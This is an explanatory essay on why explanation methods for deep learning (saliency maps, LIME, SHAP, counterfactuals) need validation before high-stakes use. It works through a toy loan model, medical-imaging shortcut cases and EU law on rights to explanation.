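# Why explanation methods need validation before deep learning is used in high-stakes decisions

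## What explanation methods are and how they work

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. Most are post-hoc, meaning that they run after training, on models that were not designed to be readable. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI, and its methods are already in common commercial use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI applied some explanation method, and 64% used SHAP, which is described below.

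People are most interested in these methods for high-stakes decisions, where a single error can seriously harm the person concerned. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives loans, places on graduate programmes and job interviews as examples. Parole, bail and medical diagnosis are also high-stakes. In online advertising, good average performance is enough because a badly chosen advert does almost no harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts it. A doctor or loan officer cannot tell from an average error rate whether a particular output is wrong, and so wants to know the reasons behind it.

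### Why the parameters do not give the reasons

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each made of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule (replacing negative totals with zero, for instance) and passes the answer on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers in the training data. Anyone who has the model can read every weight, but a single weight means little on its own because its effect depends on what all the other neurons are doing for a given input.

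A toy lender shows how quickly this starts to matter. Let I be 1 if an applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the applicant has savings. If the lender's score were 2I + S, anyone could read the reasons from the formula: income is worth two points and savings one. Now add a single term:

$$f(I,S) = 2I + S + IS$$

A high income now adds two points for an applicant without savings and three points for an applicant with them. The effect of income therefore depends on savings, even in a model with only three terms. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a network to predict law students' grades from three inputs. It had only two hidden layers of 20 neurons, but hundreds of interacting weights. Leading networks of the time had more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about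 seven items.

We can try each method on the toy lender. Suppose it approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant with both a high income and savings scores 4 and gets the loan.

### Gradient saliency maps

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually show the numbers as a heat map called a saliency map.

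Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described a simple way to make one. The method takes a trained network, an image $x_0$ and a class $c$, such as "dog", for which the network computes a score $f_c$. Close to $x_0$ the score behaves roughly like a linear formula:

$$f_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

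Back-propagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all of $w$ in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three entries in $w$, one per channel, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. The result is a heat map with the same dimensions as the original image. Radiology software often uses a related method, Grad-CAM, which computes gradients only back to the network's last convolutional layer and so gives a coarser map.

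A bright pixel in a saliency map means that a small change there would move the score a lot. This measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as a share of the score. For the successful loan applicant, if we treat I and S as continuous, the derivatives are 2 + S = 3 for income and 1 + I = 2 for savings. They add up to 5, but the score is 4. A saliency map also doesn't show what the network does with the bright region. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

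### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no derivatives. It only has to run the model, so it works on any kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it as follows:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out.
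3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula, using only a handful of the parts, that reproduces the recorded outputs as well as possible on the heavily weighted copies. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

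where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ around the input $x$, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

The loan application has two parts that can be deleted, income and savings, so there are four possible copies. Suppose a copy's weight halves with each deleted part, so that the intact application has a weight of 1, each copy with one part missing has ½, and the empty one has ¼. The best-fitting formula then gives income 2.67 points and savings 1.67. With equal weights, it would give them 2.5 and 1.5, and nothing in the lender's model shows which weighting is right.

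Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can show that the colour is the reason, since it covers the whole image. And if a model is highly non-linear even close to an input, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully there.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Start with no features known, add them one at a time, and note how much the output moves when each arrives. Then repeat for every possible order and average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into the SHAP family of methods. For feature $j$ out of $d$ features,

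$$\Phi_j(x) = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\},x) - v(J,x)\bigr)$$

where $v(J,x)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $J$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in $J$ arrive before $j$.

Two features have only two orderings. We use (0,0), an applicant with no income or savings, as the reference point that stands in for "not known".

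- Income first: the score goes from 0 to 2, then savings take it from 2 to 4. Income gets 2 and savings 2.
- Savings first: the score goes from 0 to 1, then income takes it from 1 to 4. Savings get 1 and income 3.

The averages are 2.5 for income and 1.5 for savings, and they add up to the applicant's score of 4.

This adding-up is one of three properties Lundberg and Lee use to justify the method. The others are that a missing feature gets zero credit, and that a feature never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three, given a fixed way of representing missing features, and this proof has greatly strengthened the method's reputation.

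The phrase "a fixed way" leaves a choice open, because a model needs a value for every input and someone must decide what to enter for an unknown feature. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared the options in use and found that they give very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data, such as loan applications, rarely has a neutral reference point. If the lender's reference is a customer with savings but a low income, the successful applicant's savings get no credit, because they match the reference. Another common choice is to average over the population, as the table below does for a population in which half the people have a high income and, independently, half have savings.

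| Method, applied to the applicant who scores 4 | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| LIME, weight halving with each deleted part | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Shapley values, reference (0,0) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values, reference (0,1) | 3 | 0 |
| SHAP, averaging over the population | 1.38 | 0.88 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the rows differ because each method defines "share" differently, and a customer who receives one row will not see the others. One version of SHAP fills in unknown features based on their correlation with the known ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a case in which this version gives a feature the model never uses as much credit as one it does use.

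Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The formula covers every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so software estimates the values by sampling, by regression or with shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the decision, without assigning shares or weights to the features. For example, an applicant with savings but a low income scores 1 and doesn't get a loan. The counterfactual is "With a high income, and everything else the same, you would have scored 4 and received the loan."

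For a real model somebody has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and look for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is small when the model's output on $x'$ is near the desired output $y'$. The second is the distance between $x'$ and the person's real data $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, all of which may be valid.

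The choice of distance strongly affects the result. One law student in their data had a grade-point average of 3.7, an entrance-exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. A search for changes that would make the prediction average, using a plain squared distance, returned a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible. The distance they recommend divides each change by how much that feature typically varies, and favours changing few features. With that distance, the search left the grade-point average unchanged and returned an exam score of 32.4.

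One advantage of counterfactuals over attributions is that anyone with access to the model can check them by feeding in the altered application. But each check covers only one altered application, and it tests only the model's output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a change which flips the output does not necessarily change what the model is predicting, in this case whether the customer will repay.

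### Models simple enough to read

The alternative is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation. In one of Rudin's examples, the entire model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years is a short set of rules. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules from data, and on records from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in the US justice system that takes more than 130 factors. Another of Rudin's examples is a five-line score card in which youth and prior arrests add points, being 40 or over subtracts one, and a total of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk.

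Rudin's objection to post-hoc methods is partly logical. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the complicated version. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader does not know where. This objection applies directly to LIME, which builds a simplified substitute for the model, but it applies less to counterfactuals, which don't attempt to copy the model.

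How far simple models can replace deep ones depends on the data. Rudin's claim that simple models lose little or no accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Researchers had treated attention weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on this.

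### Accurate, faithful, useful

People often run together three questions about a model that comes with explanations.

*Is the model accurate?* This compares the model's outputs with the world, and a test on fresh data can answer it without any explanation.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A bad model can still have a faithful explanation, which is what an engineer looking for the model's faults wants.

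An explanation is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

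Another property, plausibility, causes most of the confusion. It is how well an explanation matches what a person expects, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. A heat map highlighting the snow is therefore faithful even though it looks absurd, while one highlighting the animal's face would look sensible but misrepresent what the classifier used.

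A false heat map is more dangerous when it looks sensible. If a map is centred on a tumour, a radiologist cannot tell by looking whether the model used the tumour. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes such a false map as indistinguishable, on inspection, from a faithful one. Asking experts whether explanations look right therefore measures plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasons directly and compare them with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary from one task or model to another.

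### The argument for validation

A good test score is not enough for a high-stakes decision, because a model can score well by relying on patterns that will not hold in use, as the wolf classifier would on a test set full of snow. So engineers, doctors and customers want explanations, and some laws now call for them. But the methods that produce explanations are also fallible. Their results depend on choices such as a weighting, a reference point or a distance. They may assign importance to a feature unrelated to the outcome, and even a correct explanation may reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other cases. These problems are not visible in the explanation itself. The methods therefore need validation, meaning evidence that their explanations support the conclusions people will draw from them in a stated use.

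This argument is open to several objections. Better accuracy testing might make explanations unnecessary, or simple models might replace deep networks where the stakes are high. An explanation that improves decisions might be good enough, whether or not it is faithful to the model. The argument also assumes that explanations can be validated, which is far from obvious for a deep network because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

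## Why a good test score is not enough, and what engineers want from explanations

Engineers usually measure a model's accuracy by collecting data, shuffling it, training the model on most of it and testing on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data for reasons that will not hold in use. Shuffling spreads the shortcut evenly over both parts of the data, so the model does well on the test too.

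The argument for using explanations as a check on models runs like this:

1. A test score tells engineers how well a model does on data that resemble the test data.
2. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on a shortcut can score well.
3. When people start using the model elsewhere, the shortcut may stop working.
4. An explanation can reveal the shortcut before that happens.

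Researchers have documented many models that relied on shortcuts, passed the usual test and failed later. The evidence that explanations reveal these shortcuts in time is more mixed. In some of the best-known cases, researchers found the problem by testing the model on new data, and explanation methods only helped to locate the cause.

### A fault that only a heat map revealed

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. In the best-known example from image recognition, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors,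 an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They identified photographs of horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the older classifier.

The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, to both. This feature attribution method starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output:

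$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

The deep network's heat maps were brightest over the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest over a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. When the researchers edited the watermark out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

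Nobody had noticed the watermark in almost a decade of work with the benchmark. An explanation method revealed the fault and editing the photographs confirmed it, so this case supports the argument for explanations.

The deep network also used a shortcut, which was harder to find. The network accepts only square images, so the engineers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to treat plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program had sorted the heat maps into groups with similar patterns. Even faithful heat maps are of limited use if someone has to notice the right detail among thousands of them.

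### Testing at another hospital

A more demanding test uses data from a different source than the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

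A network could reach such a high score without learning much about pneumonia, because the disease was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. So about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one would have an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two proportions. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images and got 0.861. Their own network did much worse on each hospital separately than on the pooled images, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

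A network could easily exploit this, because X-rays from different hospitals look different. A separate network trained only to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To see whether pneumonia detectors use such differences, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

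| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from where it was trained and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in performance was statistically significant in every set except the balanced one.

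External testing found this fault, and the experiment with the five sets established its cause. Heat maps played a minor part. They highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but they were made from the network that identified each image's hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia.

Explanation methods did more in the case of COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several teams built detectors by combining X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such models from the published descriptions. Their AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the training sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on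 images from hospital systems they had not seen. Simpler models had the same problem. Janizek said in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (Physics World) that the choice of architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very large one.

The researchers knew from the fall in AUC that something was wrong, and saliency maps pointed to a possible cause. Some maps were bright over the lungs, but many were bright over side markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the image, or the image's edges. To test whether the side markers affected the model's output, the researchers swapped those of an infected and an uninfected patient. On the uninfected patient's X-ray, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and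 only about four of them raised the estimate more than the marker did.

DeGrave and colleagues also explain why an external test can miss a shortcut. A network can recognise a patient's sex equally well at any hospital. If men are more likely than women to be infected in both the training and external data, a model can use sex as a shortcut without performing worse on the external test.

Collapsed lungs are perhaps the clearest example. Doctors often treat them with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell in experiments on two public collections of chest X-rays when the researchers left out the images with drains. A model that detects drains could pass a test at almost any hospital, because drains are standard treatment. But it would fail patients who have just arrived in the emergency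 department, who have no drain yet and most need a diagnosis.

A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from a single institution and got AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67. An engineer can tell from those two numbers alone that the sets differ, but not how.

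### Shortcuts in foundation models

Each of these models had one task. Many developers now start instead with a foundation model, a large model that has learned general features from a huge dataset without task-specific labels, and train a small classifier on top of it. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every product built on it can inherit the problem.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found such shortcuts in several widely used models. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and tested it on X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but on the other collection, which was more varied and closer to real conditions, it wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients. To find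 the cause, the researchers used a variant of LRP that shows why the foundation model treats two images as similar. For pairs of infected patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. Breaking the errors down by source had already exposed the problem, but that requires a record of where each image came from, which the explanation method did not need.

The order was different in their factory example, a simple program that flags a product as defective when its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. Ordinary heat maps were mostly reassuring, because the largest contributions lay on the actual defects and only a smaller part was scattered over the background. The researchers then divided the contributions by level of detail, from coarse shapes to fine grain, and found that the scattered part came mostly from fine grain, which has nothing to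 do with defects. So they switched to a better version of the software that shrinks the photographs, one that smooths out fine grain. The share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images had improved. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a deep network, also became noticeably worse.

So a specialised version of an explanation method predicted a failure that the original test had not shown. But an engineer who saw only the ordinary heat maps could easily have approved the program.

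More recent work suggests engineers can do this fairly systematically. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde et al. (2025) used explanation methods to find and reduce shortcuts in four medical datasets. Their models included vision transformers, a newer type of network than those in the hospital studies. Engineers can also search the data for shortcuts without explaining any model. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes one such tool, developed by Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration.

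### What practitioners use explanations for

Where explanation methods helped in these cases, researchers treated the explanation as a hypothesis and tested it by removing a watermark, swapping a marker or replacing the resizing software. If the heat map had been wrong, the test would have shown it, and the researchers would have lost only some time. An explanation method can therefore be useful for debugging even if it is often wrong. Patients and loan applicants usually cannot test the explanations they receive, so for them it matters much more that the method is right.

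Companies used explanations mainly for debugging when researchers first asked them about it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with roughly thirty people from about twenty organisations. Most of the explanations went to engineers working on the model, and few reached the people affected by its decisions.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in software that processes text, most of them from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees most commonly wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs to clients and users, who were often reluctant to trust a system without explanations. Several also used explanations for debugging. Seven said explanations were a main requirement of their projects, including projects in finance, medicine and matching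 CVs to jobs. The interviewees mostly used SHAP and LIME, and 11 of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for what they wanted to do.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) urges the field to settle its foundations before inventing more methods. It also reports more positive answers from 34 researchers and practitioners, 26 of whom said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The two results are compatible, since a tool can help somewhat and still fall short of its purpose. Both groups are small, and neither is a random sample of the profession.

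More worryingly, 15 of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had simply assumed it. The most common check, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. An expert on horses, for example, would probably have rejected the heat map that correctly highlighted the watermark. People also tended to choose a method because it was easy to implement (18 of 34) or popular (16), and only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it.

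Firms that buy their models are in a harder position than those that build them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 34% of firms said that they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said that they only partly understood it, mainly because other companies had developed many of the models. A firm that buys a model can often run an explanation method on it, but may have no access to the training data, where the watermarks and side markers would be.

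### The case for testing outcomes instead

Some critics think the attention to a model's reasons is misplaced. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors were right to use these drugs because good evidence showed that patients did better on them. London thinks medical AI should meet the same standard, with careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in a defined use.

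In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current methods can give trustworthy explanations of decisions about individual patients. A heat map doesn't show how the model uses a bright region, so a doctor will tend to assume a sensible reason. They recommend thorough testing, both where the developers built the system and elsewhere, as a more direct route to safety.

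Breast cancer screening shows how much this approach can achieve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

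An explanation method is unlikely to produce evidence as good as this. The trial counted detected cancers, which matter directly to patients, unlike heat maps. It tested the radiologists and the software together, as a hospital would use them. If the software relies on shortcuts, including ones nobody has thought of, the result already includes their effect on these women. In the hospital cases, too, testing on new patients first exposed the faults in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models. If a hospital could use only one safeguard, a good trial would be a better choice than an explanation method.

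### What a trial leaves open

A trial measures performance under particular conditions, and those conditions change when hospitals buy new scanners or update their software. The factory program missed over six times as many defects after a change that seemed like an improvement. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Continuing to count errors after every change, as a supporter of outcome testing might recommend, works well when errors come to light quickly, but a cancer that the software misses may not appear until the next screening, a year or two later.

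Even a very large trial provides little evidence about small groups. Suppose 1% of the women in the Swedish trial, about 530 in each half, had an unusual feature, such as a rare type of implant. If six in every 1,000 of these women had cancer, each half would include about three cancers, far too few to tell whether the software helped or harmed them. If an explanation showed that the software was reacting to the implant, engineers would at least know which women to study next.

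A trial also provides only an average, while a radiologist has to judge one woman's images. London's comparison with aspirin is weaker here, because hospitals expect radiologists to overrule software when it is wrong, whereas doctors do not expect to overrule aspirin's effect in one patient. If a radiologist could see that an output depended on a marker in the corner of the image, they could disregard that output. But an unfaithful explanation could lead them to reject a correct output or accept a wrong one, and the patient would then have been better off with no explanation. This reply to London is therefore also a reason to validate the methods first.

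For many high-stakes decisions, nobody can run a trial like the Swedish one. A lender sees whether its customers repay, but it doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid unless it bears the cost of approving some of them at random. A court can't reasonably release defendants at random to see who commits a crime. People also have questions that aren't about outcomes. A rejected applicant may want to know whether the lender used a wrong figure or a characteristic it had no right to consider, and the lender's overall repayment record can't show that.

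## What the law requires of an explanation

Several laws give that applicant a right to know the reasons. In the European Union, the right comes from data protection law, consumer credit law and the AI Act, parts of which do not apply yet. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Bank supervisors also expect banks to understand the models they use, whether or not a customer asks for an explanation.

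Nearly all these rules require an explanation to be clear. A few also require it to describe accurately what the model did, but none specifies how a company should show that it does. A 2022 US circular came closest, but the agency that issued it reportedly withdrew it three years later.

### The customer who was refused a phone contract

The leading European judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

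CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The firm went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The firm had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and the court found that she could not understand her score from this.

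The explanation also appeared to be false. The score the firm sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The firm provided nothing further after losing, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the firm would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Anyone with the formula and the list could check whether the formula produced those scores.

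The Vienna court then asked the CJEU several questions, including whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether the decision was actually based on it. Otherwise, the Vienna court reasoned, companies could give false information and the right would be useless.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Providing only a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. A complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal.

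The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy them. But the court answered the question about checking together with two others, and its answer includes no right to check the explanation. Its only comments on verification concern the input data. CK may make sure that the firm has her correct address and date of birth, but she has no right to test whether her address affected the score in the way the firm describes.

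A data protection authority or court could test the explanation on the person's behalf. Authorities can demand any information they need from a company, and a company that claims a trade secret must hand the material to an authority or court. The Vienna court had suggested that the authority or court could also verify the explanation, but the CJEU mentioned only that it must weigh the company's secrecy against the person's right of access. The CJEU did not require a test or specify what one would involve.

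For a credit score based on a formula with a few factors, the expert's list would be a good test. But a deep network's formula contains millions of weights, so the company would have to summarise it with an explanation method. A list of past scores could confirm the formula without showing that the summary was right.

The court did say that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which is easier to check because an authority with access to the model could confirm it directly.

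The right mainly covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU rejected this argument in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The right still doesn't cover decisions in which a person genuinely weighs the model's output against other evidence, as a radiologist should.

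### New rights for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, covers some of those mixed decisions. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond and ask for a review.

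Whether a review guards against false explanations depends on what the reviewer can see. An employee who reopens the file may have only the model's score and the list of reasons the customer received. If the list is wrong, the employee could uphold the refusal for reasons the model never used. The directive doesn't require the lender to test the method that produced the list.

### The AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It places most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

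Hospital software shows how the duties fit together. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care. When the unit is full, coordinators use the predictions to help decide whom to move to another ward. If the program counts as high-risk, its developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

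Article 13 requires the developer to make the program transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The hospital must assign competent staff to oversee it. The coordinator who reads the explanation has no direct claim on the developer, and Hummel and colleagues criticise the Act for paying little attention to such users.

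The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate the system is and which metrics the provider used to test this. The instructions don't have to state how accurate the system's explanations are, only describe any features that help explain its output. A hospital would learn from them how often the predicted length of stay was wrong, but not how often the reasons given for the prediction were wrong.

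The Act arguably requires more than this. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Nobody can do that reliably with a misleading tool, so a court or regulator could decide that providers must test their explanation methods, although the Act contains no explicit requirement to do so.

Under Article 86 of the Act, people can ask for an explanation when a deployer's decision is based on output from an Annex III system and seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It also does not cover Annex I systems, so a patient whose doctor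 relied on AI in a medical device may have no right under Article 86.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026, an amending regulation moved the high-risk rules for Annex III to 2 December 2027, and the rules for Annex I products follow on 2 August 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules and none of the timeline's milestones mentions it. It may have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it is hard to use before the high-risk rules apply.

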